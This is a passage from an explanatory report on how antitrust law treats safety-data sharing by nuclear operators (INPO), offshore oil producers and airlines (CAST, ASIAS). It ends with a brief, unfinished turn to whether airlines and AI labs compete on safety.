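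There also seems to be no antitrust ruling on INPO, no complaint against it and no government letter clearing it. The closest document is a letter from the Department of Justice (1996) to a separate joint venture through which nuclear utilities planned to share resources and buy goods together.

The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. According to Scientific American's *Safety First*, it noted that oil companies might need an antitrust exemption to inspect one another in the same way. Nuclear utilities had by then inspected one another for three decades without an exemption.

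### Why nobody challenged it

The best explanation for the early decades is that utilities barely competed for customers. In 1979 a utility typically had the exclusive right to sell electricity in its area, at rates set by a state commission. If a reactor in Ohio closed for six months, a utility in Philadelphia could not win the Ohio company's customers or raise its own rates to exploit the shortage. A rival's restart date would have been very useful to a chlorine maker, but the reactor's was of little use to the Philadelphia utility. Utilities did sell power to one another, so a neighbour might have profited from knowing who would soon need to buy, but federal regulators controlled those prices too.

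In a presentation, James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed weak competition, almost identical technology and few worries about trade secrets among the nuclear industry's peculiarities. Similar technology makes a lesson from one plant useful at others. In a competitive market it would also have a drawback, because similar products make it easier for companies to coordinate. The oil industry has neither such uniform technology nor so few companies. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the oil spill commission counted only 26 utilities with reactors, at 66 sites, and found that oil executives worried about revealing their own techniques.

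A plaintiff would also have trouble showing harm, because American reactors' output rose after 1979. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 percent of what it would have produced running constantly at full power. By 2007 the median was above 91 percent. INPO wasn't solely responsible, since regulators and owners were also making changes, but 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linked its work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This argument would help INPO even in a competitive market.

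Regulation by the NRC explains less, because the NRC oversaw the plants but did not approve INPO's rules, and its agreements with INPO were not legally binding. A presidential commission had asked the industry to police itself, which may have made enforcers reluctant to interfere. But such a request is hardly a legal defence, since the government had encouraged the car makers to cooperate on pollution and then sued them for it.

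Few people had both a reason to sue and a good chance of winning. The Supreme Court has held since 1922 that customers cannot recover triple damages by arguing that a rate approved by regulators would have been lower without a conspiracy. That rule gives immunity from some claims, but it protects the approved rate, not INPO. A utility with a poor rating could have sued, but the suit would have drawn attention to the rating. A manufacturer whose valves INPO had criticised would have had a stronger motive, like Hydrolevel's, though many suppliers chose to take part in INPO's work instead.

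The industry has faced antitrust litigation over other kinds of information. In 2025 two workers sued the companies behind every commercial nuclear plant in the country. Cohen Milstein's *Class Action Complaint* (2025) alleges that the companies had shared pay data, including planned raises, since 2003. INPO is neither a defendant nor one of the four associations whose meetings the complaint lists as opportunities to collude. One company, NextEra, agreed in May 2026 to pay $9.5 million to settle, according to Law360's *Dorrell et al v. Constellation Energy Corporation et al*. In August the judge dismissed the suit as filed too late, but PYMNTS reports that he gave the workers 45 days to seek permission to amend it.

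The utilities had always competed for trained staff, even when they didn't compete for customers, so the lawsuit concerned a market in which they were rivals and information that bears directly on price. It suggests that antitrust law has left INPO alone more because of the kind of data it handles and the lack of competition for customers than because of any general tolerance of cooperation in the nuclear industry. The evidence is thin, since no court has decided whether the pay exchange was illegal. Utilities also now compete for customers in some states, which began opening their electricity markets in the 1990s.

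### Could INPO's power to suspend a member be a boycott?

INPO's power over a failing member would probably trouble a court more than its event reports would. If a company doesn't respond to criticism, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. INPO had never done so by 2007, but it acknowledged that suspension would significantly affect the company's operations and limit its ability to get insurance. This would be a serious threat because the NRC requires reactor owners to carry insurance or equivalent protection, normally at least $1.06 billion, to clean up their own sites after an accident.

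The closest precedent is a 1985 Supreme Court case about a cooperative of office-supply shops that expelled a member. The Court applied the rule of reason because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something the expelled member needed to compete. INPO's position is weaker because every operator belongs to it, and a suspended company could not easily find another insurer or another source of the industry's accumulated reports.

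INPO's best defence would be that the other members had nothing to gain from suspending a plant's operator. A utility with a monopoly in Georgia would win no customers if a plant in Michigan lost its insurance. INPO's inspection records and the warnings it gives before suspending anyone would also help show that safety wasn't a pretext. INPO could not rely on the gain in safety itself after the engineers' case, but it could argue that more reliable plants benefited customers.

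In practice INPO has relied on embarrassment. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had repeatedly criticised the plant's management. Early in 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, calling the plant an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. The company's two most senior executives soon left. There was no boycott for a court to condemn, because no other utility had refused to deal with Philadelphia Electric and the company's directors remained free to ignore the letter.

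## Does the nuclear model escape antitrust trouble where companies compete?

INPO developed among utilities that could not take one another's customers, so its decades without an antitrust case are weak evidence of whether rivals could copy it. Better evidence came later, when many states opened their electricity markets to competition and reactor owners kept sharing safety information without any known antitrust challenge. The model has spread less easily to new reactor companies and offshore oil producers, which compete on their technology, though antitrust law is only one possible reason.

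### What the Justice Department told other nuclear ventures

The Justice Department has written business review letters to three joint ventures of nuclear companies and objected to none of them. The first was the Advanced Reactor Corporation, through which sixteen utilities, the industry's research institute and the US Department of Energy planned to develop standard reactor designs. The Department of Justice (1992) concluded that this work was so commercially risky that no member was likely to try it alone. The venture would therefore displace no competition and might produce something new. INPO could make a similar argument, because no utility could have compiled the whole industry's event reports by itself.

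The second letter went to the Utilities Service Alliance, eight utilities that wanted to cut costs because they expected more competition. They planned to lend one another staff and equipment and to buy some supplies together. Bingaman (1996), who wrote the letter as head of the department's Antitrust Division, dealt mainly with the danger that the members would use their joint buying power to force down suppliers' prices. That danger was small because the eight utilities produced about 7 percent of American nuclear power, and the alliance would stop admitting members once they owned 38 reactors, 35 percent of the total. Its code of conduct also barred members from discussing electricity prices, marketing or output plans, and the alliance would not disclose any single member's costs.

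The third venture, the STARS Alliance, came closest to INPO's work. Its seven members each ran one plant, all of a similar design and age. They wanted to share best practices, staff and spare parts, and to plan together for the rules the NRC was writing after Fukushima. The Department of Justice said in a July 2012 letter that it would not challenge them. The members owned 13 of the country's 104 reactors, mostly sold their electricity in different regions, and would not share sensitive information on prices or marketing. A second letter that December covered joint purchasing.

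In Texas and in California, two STARS members did sell into the same market. The Department of Justice's *Digest of Business Reviews* explains that even there the members did not set the price. The operator of a wholesale electricity market buys from the cheapest plants first, and the most expensive plant it needs sets the price for all of them. Reactors are cheap to run, so they rarely set the price.

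This argument is weaker when a reactor breaks down. More expensive plants must then replace its power, and a competitor can profit from knowing how long the repair will take. San Onofre, one of the two Californian plants in STARS, had been out of service since January 2012 with damaged steam generators. It never restarted, and electricity in California became more expensive to produce. Companies that lend one another repair crews can hardly avoid learning when a plant will be down, so a ban on discussing prices doesn't remove all the risk.

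In the STARS letter, the department also named safety as a possible benefit to competition, alongside lower costs and higher output. This is consistent with the Supreme Court's ruling against the engineers because the department had found no harm to competition that safety would need to excuse. The benefits also reached customers. *DOJ Has No Current Plan to Challenge Nuclear Power Plant Operators' Proposal* (Assam, 2012) reports that the letter gave fewer reactor outages as an example of higher output. Members of a safety pool that keeps plants running can make this argument more easily than members of a pool that requires them to produce less.

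None of the letters concerned INPO or any other body that covers the whole industry. INPO could not rely on the reasoning about small market shares, because its members run every commercial reactor in the country. It could still argue that many members sell in different regions and that it excludes prices and power marketing from what they share. But its members do exchange figures on past output, and the Utilities Service Alliance's ban on discussing output plans may not have covered such figures.

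The department has treated reactor owners as companies that can compete, and it has intervened when it thought a combination of power companies would raise prices. In 2011 it let Exelon and Constellation, both large owners of reactors, merge only if they sold some power plants. It demanded sales again when Constellation bought Calpine, a gas-power company. Ceccio (2026) notes in *Power Play* that nearly fifteen years separated these two interventions, partly because federal and state energy regulators also review such mergers.

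### Safety and sharing after electricity deregulation

*Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) reports that regulated utilities ran the reactors for the industry's first four decades, and that most owned only one or two. From the late 1990s, many states let the market set electricity prices. Almost half of the reactors passed to merchant owners, which sell power at market prices and cannot count on a state commission to let them recover their costs.

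In *Sharing Regulatory Perspectives*, Jackson (1997), chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), listed three concerns about this change: whether owners would have enough money to dismantle old plants, whether the grid would stay reliable, and whether pressure to cut costs would affect safe operation. The NRC's *Final Policy Statement on the Restructuring and Economic Deregulation* (1997) summarises 32 public comments on its plans. One commenter predicted that competition would discourage companies from reporting safety events early and from keeping INPO going. The NRC replied that it shared many of the commenters' concerns about safety programmes but did not discuss INPO specifically.

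The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then paid for a study of industries that had already been deregulated. *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, published in 2001, examined American airlines and railways and British nuclear power. Airlines and railways generally had better safety records after deregulation than before. Railways halved their workforce but spent five times as much a year on their track. British reactor managers gave more attention to equipment reliability, because breakdowns now cost them revenue.

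The study also found problems in all three industries, especially where companies merged quickly or cut too many staff. British regulators added a condition to reactor licences after job cuts left plants short of experienced people and dependent on contractors. The most important finding for safety pooling was a concern that railway companies had begun to under-report safety problems. The researchers warned against expecting American reactors to repeat the good results. Aviation safety had been improving for decades anyway, and subsidies had protected the British nuclear companies.

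Later research on American reactors was more reassuring. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at plants sold to merchant owners with changes over the same years at plants that stayed under price regulation. The sold plants had fewer malfunctions that forced an unplanned change in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced more electricity. In a summary of the research, Hausman suggests that merchant owners improved their maintenance because every day out of service cost them that day's profit. A regulated utility could often pass its costs on to customers, so it had less reason to get a plant running again quickly.

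The improvement may be smaller than these results suggest. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrects several problems in the data and methods of this research and finds a much weaker effect on emergency shutdowns. Leaving out 2008 and 2009 makes the effect statistically insignificant. Neither study found that competition made the plants less safe, but neither could measure the risk of a catastrophe, because catastrophes are too rare to appear in the data. Hausman also cautions that the incentive depends on a regulator able to close an unsafe plant, and that an owner about to retire a reactor might skip repairs.

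There is less evidence on whether the companies kept sharing, and no study appears to have measured whether plants reported less to INPO after merchant owners bought them. In about 1999, as the sales were beginning, Nuclear Engineering International reported that INPO was still tracking the plants' performance. Significant safety events had fallen from 2.38 per reactor in 1985 to 0.04 in 1998, but nearly all of this improvement came before the market opened. The figures for 2006 and 2007 are more useful, because by then merchant companies owned many of the reactors. Every operator was still a member, and the companies were still sending INPO large numbers of event reports and inspectors. INPO survived, contrary to the commenter's fear, but the reports may have become less candid, which these totals do not measure.

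Competition to sell electricity probably did not weaken reactor operators' reasons for sharing safety data, because customers cannot tell one reactor's power from another's. A company loses no sales by teaching a rival how to inspect a diesel generator, and it still suffers if the rival has an accident. The most obvious commercially sensitive information is whether a plant is running, but the NRC already publishes every reactor's power level each day. The date a broken reactor will restart is more valuable, but a data pool can leave it out.

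Deregulation also put more reactors under the same owners. A company with a dozen plants can learn a good deal from its own staff, which may make INPO less important to it. A market with fewer and larger owners also raises more antitrust concern. The companies' exchanges through INPO may therefore carry more legal risk now than in 1979, even if the safety reports look much the same.

### The new reactor companies

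Companies that design reactors compete more directly than utilities did, because buyers choose among different designs and a fault in one helps competitors sell theirs. TerraPower's *CEO Statement* (2026), for example, mentions an agreement with Meta for up to eight TerraPower plants by 2035. A report that such a design needs a new cooling pump, and that its first plant will open a year late, would interest every company bidding for the same customers.

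INPO's programme for reactor suppliers had eleven members in April 2026, including established manufacturers such as Westinghouse and GE Vernova Hitachi and newcomers such as NuScale, X-energy and TerraPower. Camacho reports that INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with another seven companies and was in early talks with five more. Direct competitors are therefore willing to deal with the same safety body, at least when it promises to protect their secrets.

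The companies closest to starting their reactors were more hesitant. Nine companies were in a Department of Energy pilot programme, for which President Trump had set a goal of sustained nuclear reactions by 4 July 2026. Only one of the nine, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's supplier programme. Oklo hoped to join as early as that year. Deep Fission and Last Energy said membership was possible. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit to a system built around larger reactors, because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small ones.

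Several of the companies outside the programme in April were soon running reactors. *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality* (Patel, 2026) reports that Antares, which had not answered Camacho's questions, was the first in the pilot to achieve a self-sustaining reaction. POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* reports that Valar Atomics came second and that Aalo's reactor was the fourth to start by 4 July. These were test reactors, so the companies could still join INPO before selling any electricity.

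None of the companies gave antitrust law as a reason for staying out. This is weak evidence, since a company has little reason to discuss its legal worries with a reporter, but the other explanations are convincing. Scott Morris, a consultant who used to work at the NRC, told Camacho that a new business will question any cost that does not directly help it make money, and that newcomers have not yet seen INPO's benefits. Lessons about the valves of a large water-cooled plant may also be of limited use to Antares, which cools its reactor with pipes of sodium, and Valar, which uses gas.

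The newcomers also have less to lose from damage to the industry's reputation. An accident at a small test reactor could cost the owner of twenty large plants far more than it cost the start-up, which may own nothing else. INPO's established members therefore have a strong reason to want the start-ups as members, while a start-up may reasonably think it is being asked to pay to protect somebody else's business.

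In July 2026 TerraPower became the first company with an advanced design to join INPO as an operating member, so it is now in the same system as the utilities. It is building its first plant, a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, and according to Nuclear News it plans to apply for an operating licence by March 2028. Its membership shows that a company competing on design can accept INPO's terms, but not yet how candid the company will be about its failures, because the plant is not due to be finished until 2030.

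If more designers join, INPO will find it harder to argue that its members gain nothing from one another's exclusion. Suppose a committee that included employees of established manufacturers wrote a training standard that only large water-cooled plants could easily meet, and insurers then charged a start-up more for failing it. The start-up could make much the same complaint as Hydrolevel, the maker of boiler devices. INPO has some protection because the utilities that dominate its board buy reactors rather than sell them. It has also invited newcomers onto a committee that advises it on new plants, which would make a standard written against them less likely.

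### Offshore oil after Deepwater Horizon

Oil companies had the clearest opportunity to copy INPO. In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing eleven workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig and causing the largest offshore spill in American history. The government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf for months, so companies with good records lost work too. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster concluded that the industry's safety problems went beyond BP, and it urged oil companies to set up their own safety institute, modelled partly on INPO.

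The two obstacles the commission saw, antitrust law and executives' fear of revealing their techniques, are related but different. Antitrust law is concerned with information that would help rivals stop competing, while an executive who refuses to share a drilling method usually fears that rivals will use it to compete harder.

The most sensitive facts in an offshore report also differ from those in the chlorine maker's. Oil sells at a price set on a world market, so competitors learn very little about what they can charge from the restart date of one platform. They gain much more from knowing what the well revealed about the rock. Companies bid against one another in sealed auctions for the right to drill under federal waters, and a company that knows what its neighbour found can judge how much to offer for the next block. To protect this competition, the government bars the largest oil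 companies from bidding jointly with one another.

An investigator explaining a blowout must often describe the well's pressure and rock layers. De-identification could remove the company's name and the location, but an expert may recognise the well from its geology, and a report without the geology may not explain the accident. The gasket report doesn't have this problem because its commercial details have nothing to do with why the gasket failed. A body with its own staff could read the full record and pass on only the lesson, which is roughly how INPO treats much of what it receives.

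The industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 inside the American Petroleum Institute, the oil companies' trade association, although the commission had said a safety body should operate apart from the institute because the institute lobbies. The centre collects counts of serious incidents and other safety indicators from its members, along with reports of accidents and near misses that others could learn from. It publishes the members' combined results without naming companies. It also accredits the outside auditors who check companies' safety management systems.

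The centre lacks the features that made INPO's pooling effective. It does not send teams of competitors' engineers to grade each company's operations, and chief executives do not have to sit among rivals who know their company's grade. Oil companies also do not depend on a mutual insurer like the nuclear industry's, and the largest carry much of their own risk. A careless member therefore faces far less pressure to improve.

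Antitrust law may have contributed to this weaker design, but the evidence does not show how much. Congress passed no exemption, yet the centre has operated since 2011 without any known antitrust case. In 2010, fear of antitrust law did not stop four rivals, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell, from agreeing to build an expensive shared system for capping blown-out wells. The association's wish to keep control and the companies' desire to protect their methods could explain the missing inspections equally well.

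Offshore companies and their workers can also report near misses to SafeOCS, a programme run by the federal Bureau of Transportation Statistics. By law, the bureau may not tell the public or the offshore safety regulator who filed a report. The programme gives companies no antitrust immunity, but it lets them pool safety data without handing their raw reports to a competitor or a trade association.

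## What does the government's role in CAST and ASIAS do for airlines that share data?

Airlines compete for customers far more directly than nuclear utilities did when they founded INPO, and they pool records of ordinary flights as well as failures. The federal government is also much more involved in the pooling. Its officials co-chair the airlines' safety team and help decide which studies go ahead. Their involvement gives airlines strong confidentiality and makes an antitrust suit less likely, but it does not make airlines immune from antitrust law.

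### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Between July 1994 and January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, in which 841 people died. A ValuJet crash killed 110 of them in May 1996, and the loss of TWA Flight 800 killed 230 that July. In February 1997 a White House commission under Vice President Al Gore set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent within ten years. It urged the industry and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control, to work out together how to do it.

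CAST began that year. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described its methods in AeroSafety World (2007). CAST has one industry chair and one government chair, and each member organisation sends officials senior enough to commit it to specific actions. The members include Boeing, Airbus, the airlines' trade associations, pilots' unions, the FAA, NASA and the Defense Department. Taking part is voluntary, but CAST expects every member to support its agreements. Members keep one another's remarks confidential and need the owner's permission to pass on sensitive data.

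CAST first tackled crashes in which the crew flies a sound aircraft into the ground without realising the danger. One group studied ten such accidents, wrote out the sequence of events in each, and proposed 106 possible remedies. A second group assessed whether each was technically possible, affordable, quick enough and acceptable to the public, and reduced the list to eight projects. CAST later applied the method to other kinds of accident. By 2007, it expected its plan to cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years and to cut the average cost of accidents from $90 a flight to $32.

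Whether CAST met its goal depends on which figure one uses. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that the fatality risk of American commercial aviation fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008. In December 2007, Matthews gave a reduction of 73 percent, which came from a model. CAST's measurement team had estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk of each accident in its records, and then tracked how many projects the industry had carried out.

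The 83 percent figure also reflects more than CAST's work. The road safety regulator NHTSA (2016), in a summary of what it could learn from aviation, credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", though a manager quoted in MITRE's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* gives CAST all the credit. An unusually bad run of accidents had prompted the goal, so some improvement was likely anyway, and there was no comparable group of American airlines outside CAST to measure against. CAST probably prevented some crashes, since it chose remedies for known causes, but the figures cannot show how many.

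### One flight's data in ASIAS

As crashes became rarer, investigators had less to learn from, so in October 2007 the FAA and the industry launched ASIAS to look for signs of danger in flights that had landed safely.

Suppose an airliner is descending towards an airport among hills, and its terrain alarm sounds even though it is at a safe height. The flight recorder stores its movements and the alarm. After landing, the pilot describes the event in a report to the airline's safety programme. A crash investigator would never see either record, because there was no crash.

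The airline has signed an agreement with the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs a federally funded research centre for aviation. The agreement lets MITRE's analysts use both records for safety work. According to ASIAS, the airline still owns its data, and no other participant can look at it directly.

As the data comes in, MITRE removes the names in the pilot's report and details such as the aircraft's tail number. It then combines the recorder data and the report with radar tracks, weather and other sources. MITRE encrypts and removes the details of the individual flight before it joins the records, according to an FAA report to Congress (2020). Analysts learn more from the combined records than from any one source, because the recorder shows when the alarm sounded, the pilot explains how the crew understood it, and the radar shows the whole path of the flight.

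One false alarm means little, but hundreds in the same place suggest a fault in the equipment or the route. A joint board of government and industry representatives must authorise a full study before the analysts can begin. In the first ASIAS study, completed in 2008, MITRE's analysts identified what was setting off terrain alarms when aircraft were in no danger. Pilots who hear too many false alarms may ignore a real one. CAST turned the findings into three safety measures. Other studies have led to new flight procedures, redesigned cockpit equipment and extra training.

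The airline also gets a benchmark comparing its record with the average for participating airlines. It can learn, for example, that its crews hear twice as many terrain alarms as the average, but not which competitor does best.

ASIAS then checks whether the measures work. CAST had encouraged pilots to break off a landing if the aircraft was too fast, too high or otherwise unstable, but *No Turning Back* (Rosenkrans, 2011) reports that the data showed this advice was working less well than hoped. In 2014 CAST adopted its first measures based entirely on ASIAS data, without an accident to prompt them. They addressed aircraft straying from planned departure routes, which can bring two aircraft too close together.

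### Who takes part and who sees the results

ASIAS began with four airlines by MITRE's count, or seven by its own. By about 2022, 46 airlines were contributing data, and together they accounted for more than 99 percent of American airline operations. ASIAS now has agreements with more than 220 operators, including flight schools and operators of business jets and helicopters. In 2020 its analysts could draw on 31 million flight records from airlines and half a million safety reports.

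Some of the nuclear ventures cited their small market share in their defense, but ASIAS could not, because it covers almost the whole industry. However, airlines outside ASIAS lose much less than a utility outside INPO would. Rosenkrans found that they still received most of the results through CAST, their trade associations and the twice-yearly Infoshare meetings, where airlines discuss safety problems with the FAA and one another. An excluded airline would therefore struggle to show that ASIAS had withheld something it needed to compete.

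Government access also has limits. *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), from the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, found that FAA inspectors had only limited access to ASIAS. A later review by the same office found that inspectors were still not getting national trends that could have helped them, according to a summary by the International Federation of Airworthiness. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, gained access to summarised data case by case, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

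These limits reassure airlines that the regulator will not use their own reports to punish them. They also mean that the regulator knows less than its seat on the board might suggest. Inspectors can still act on the published conclusions. An airline may refuse a CAST measure, but the FAA expects it to consider the risks that CAST and ASIAS have identified, and an inspector may watch it more closely if it has not.

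### The confidentiality rules

In the 1990s some airlines studied their flight-recorder data but let the FAA inspect it only on their premises, because a journalist or competitor might use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain any copy the agency took. Congress responded in 1996 with a law allowing the FAA to withhold safety information that companies provide voluntarily. The agency must first find that disclosure would discourage companies from providing the information, that the information helps the agency do its job, and that withholding it is consistent with the agency's safety duties.

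The FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) put this law into effect as Part 193 of the federal aviation regulations. About 34 commenters, including newspapers, responded to the draft. Some argued that the FAA should require airlines to report instead. The agency replied that companies that are required to report tend to report only what the rule demands. Another commenter called it paternalistic to withhold facts because the public might misunderstand them. The FAA conceded that the risk of misunderstanding was not a good reason by itself, but said that airlines feared it and would not hand over the data without protection.

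Part 193 applies to a programme only once the FAA issues an order for it, as the agency did most recently for airline employees' safety reports in its *Amended Designation of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Information* (2023). The FAA may still disclose protected information to correct a continuing danger or to support a criminal investigation. The current law, in the U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*, also binds other agencies and private parties that receive the information from the FAA.

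These rules cover what the FAA holds and passes on. Airlines protect much of the ASIAS data by giving it to MITRE under contract instead of to the FAA. As with INPO's reports, a court might still order an airline to produce its own copies. Hospitals have stronger protection because a federal privilege keeps some of their safety records out of lawsuits.

The FAA now wants to extend Part 193 to a newer body, the U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST), which grew out of the ASIAS board. USAST also has one chair from industry and one from government. CAST is now one of several teams under USAST, alongside teams for private flying and helicopters. When someone reports a problem that could affect many operators, USAST enters it in a registry, checks that it is real and gives it to the appropriate team to solve.

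The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) would protect the registry, minutes of meetings and early analyses until USAST has confirmed a problem and approved its publication. It would indefinitely protect information about which companies have adopted a recommended safety measure and how well it worked. It would not protect reports of crimes, drug use, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct. The trade association NATA (2025) supported the plan. The comment period ended on 2 September 2025. No final order appears to have followed, as FR Tracker's *Docket No. FAA-2025-1193* lists only the original proposal.

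Under this proposal, passengers could not find out from the FAA which airlines had declined a safety measure. An airline could still tell passengers that it had adopted one, although airlines have long had a norm against competing on safety.

An accident in January 2025 strengthens the case for more openness. An airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The safety problems the NTSB (2026) found included a lack of "proactive data sharing and safety analysis" by the FAA and the Army. According to FedScoop, the investigators concluded that the FAA's air traffic organisation had several chances to recognise the danger. The NTSB asked the FAA to create a public database of close encounters between aircraft, so that people outside the agency could also see where they were becoming common.

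### Why official approval is not immunity

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), an exchange between airlines is not necessarily lawful just because a federal agency helped to organise it.

In 1935 and 1936 a group of oil companies bought surplus gasoline in the Midwest to keep it from pushing down the price. They argued that federal officials had known of the purchases and encouraged them. When the scheme began, the National Industrial Recovery Act let companies obtain immunity for some joint conduct, but only through a formal process that ended in the President's approval, which the oil companies had not obtained. The Supreme Court held that the purchases would have no immunity even if government employees had "winked at them or tacitly approved them". Congress had said how companies could become exempt, and officials without authority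 to grant exemptions could not create another way. Even a valid approval would have lapsed when the act expired in June 1935.

The FAA's position in CAST is similar. The agency can co-chair the team, approve its studies and praise the results, but it has no general power to excuse airlines from the Sherman Act. In 2018 House and Senate committees commended ASIAS and asked the FAA to speed up its development, but that did not give ASIAS members a statutory exemption. The 1996 confidentiality law does not mention antitrust.

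*Socony* leaves some room for a safety pool to use the government's participation as evidence. The oil companies had fixed prices, so the per se rule applied, and the Court refused to consider the officials' encouragement because the reasonableness of the scheme was not at issue. Reasonableness would be at issue for an exchange of safety data, which a court would normally judge under the rule of reason. The airlines could then use the FAA's role to help explain the exchange's purpose and operation, but not to excuse harm to competition.

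### The immunity that airlines can obtain

Airlines can get antitrust immunity, but for a different kind of cooperation. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the Secretary of Transportation can exempt agreements between airlines on international routes. The airlines must file the agreement, and the department must notify the Attorney General and the Secretary of State and let them comment. If the agreement would substantially reduce competition, the Secretary of Transportation may approve it only if it meets a serious transportation need or brings important public benefits that a less restrictive arrangement could not achieve.

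The resulting immunity can cover conduct that could otherwise lead to criminal charges. From 2016 it allowed Delta and Aeromexico to set prices and schedules together and share revenue on flights between the United States and Mexico, according to Fortune (2025).

Such immunity comes with conditions, and the government can withdraw it. For example, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) requires American Airlines and Japan Airlines to submit detailed passenger data and a confidential progress report every year. In September 2025, the department revoked the immunity of Delta and Aeromexico because it objected to Mexico's limits on flights at Mexico City's airport. A federal appeals court overturned the revocation on 20 August 2026 (Mosner, 2026, *Eleventh Circuit Vacates DOT Order Withdrawing Delta-Aeromexico Antitrust Immunity*). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the court did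 not decide whether the partnership still deserves immunity and that the department may try again with a better-supported order.

CAST and ASIAS could not get the same protection for much of their work, because the law excludes agreements about domestic flights. Airlines with immunity to set fares to Mexico together therefore lack it when they compare false alarms on domestic flights over Denver.

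### What government participation still changes

Without immunity, the airlines depend on how they have designed the pool, and the government's participation makes that design more convincing.

The government's role helps airlines show that safety is the real purpose of sharing data. A government commission set CAST's original goal, and CAST chooses its projects by estimating how many accidents they would prevent. This evidence would carry more weight than a statement of good intentions from the airlines' lawyers, but it would not be conclusive, because the car makers had government encouragement too.

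Of all CAST's work, its decisions about cost most resemble the car makers' case. Airlines and manufacturers jointly decide that some safety improvements are too expensive to recommend. If they also promised one another not to install these improvements, they would be limiting competition over safety. CAST's recommendations are voluntary, so each airline remains free to do more. The FAA, which co-chairs CAST, takes part in the discussion and can require an improvement by regulation if it thinks the industry has recommended too little. Its presence would also make it harder for the companies to hide their individual views from the regulator.

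The joint board also limits the scope of the work. ASIAS's rules allow its data to be used only to find and reduce safety problems that affect the whole system, and the airlines cannot commission a study of fares or capacity on their own. This limit matters because flight records can contain commercial information that a competitor on the same route would find useful. Fuel use reveals part of an airline's costs, and an aircraft's take-off weight gives a rough idea of how full it is.

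MITRE holds the data, so competitors don't see those details. Unlike Agri Stats, MITRE has no commercial interest in the data it handles, and it returns averages and safety findings. De-identification would still fail if a group was too small. If only two airlines flew a certain aircraft, each could use the average and its own figures to work out the other's.

Government officials can also be witnesses. Airline managers are unlikely to discuss fares in front of the FAA, and if someone later accused them of doing so, the officials could testify about what they had heard. Their presence is more useful at a formal CAST meeting than at a large gathering such as Infoshare, where competitors can also talk privately. The officials attend as safety experts and may not recognise every remark that would worry an antitrust lawyer.

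Finally, the government is less likely to sue. There appears to have been no antitrust case against CAST or ASIAS, and to bring one, the Justice Department would have to challenge a programme that another federal agency helps to run. But this restraint depends on policy, which can change. The government reversed its position on Delta and Aeromexico's partnership nine years after approving it.

Private plaintiffs could still sue, though passengers would struggle to show that comparing terrain alarms had raised their fares. A manufacturer would have a better case if analysts in an ASIAS study wrongly blamed its alarm and airlines then stopped buying it. The FAA's approval of the study would be evidence that the process was fair, but it wouldn't prevent the lawsuit.

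## Do airlines compete on safety, and do AI labs?

Airlines almost never tell customers that they are safer than other airlines, so an airline that shares its near misses with ASIAS has little reason to fear that a competitor will advertise them. AI labs, however, advertise some kinds of safety and publish tests in which rivals' models do worse than their own.

### The airline norm

In *Close Calls*, Sununu (2026) told a Senate subcommittee on behalf of the main American airlines' trade association that "airlines do not compete on safety" and share information instead. No regulation requires this, but the industry keeps to the custom because companies that break it annoy their customers.

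Slate's *The Aviation Industry Can’t Give In to the Temptation to Compete* (2020), by the aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia, describes an advertisement that Airbus ran in 1999, when its four-engined A340 was losing sales to Boeing's twin-engined 777. The advertisement showed a jet above a stormy sea, with a caption suggesting that anyone over the middle of the Pacific would want four engines. Airlines objected strongly. Gordon Bethune, who ran Continental, told Airbus that the advertisement made Continental less likely to trust Airbus's products, and Airbus withdrew it. Twenty years later, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, neither Airbus nor the airlines that had chosen other aircraft used Boeing's troubles in their sales pitches.

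Airlines used to promote safety more openly. In the 1930s they advertised their safety records because they had to persuade a frightened public to fly at all. Crashes had killed 61 people in the United States in 1929, which Fly the Branded Skies' *Why safety isn’t safe*, a blog post on airline marketing, equates to about 7,000 deaths a year at modern passenger numbers. By 1967 it had become risky to mention the subject in advertising. Pacific Air Lines ran a full-page newspaper advertisement that joked about passengers' fear, and within days its vice president of marketing and its director of advertising had lost their jobs.

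Pan Am was one of the last big American airlines to boast about safety. According to *Why Airlines Don't Talk About Safety In Their Ads* (Linshi, 2015), it was presenting itself as both the safest and the most secure airline shortly before a bomb destroyed its Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, killing 270 people. An aviation security expert told Linshi that the bombing finally convinced other airlines to stop making such claims.

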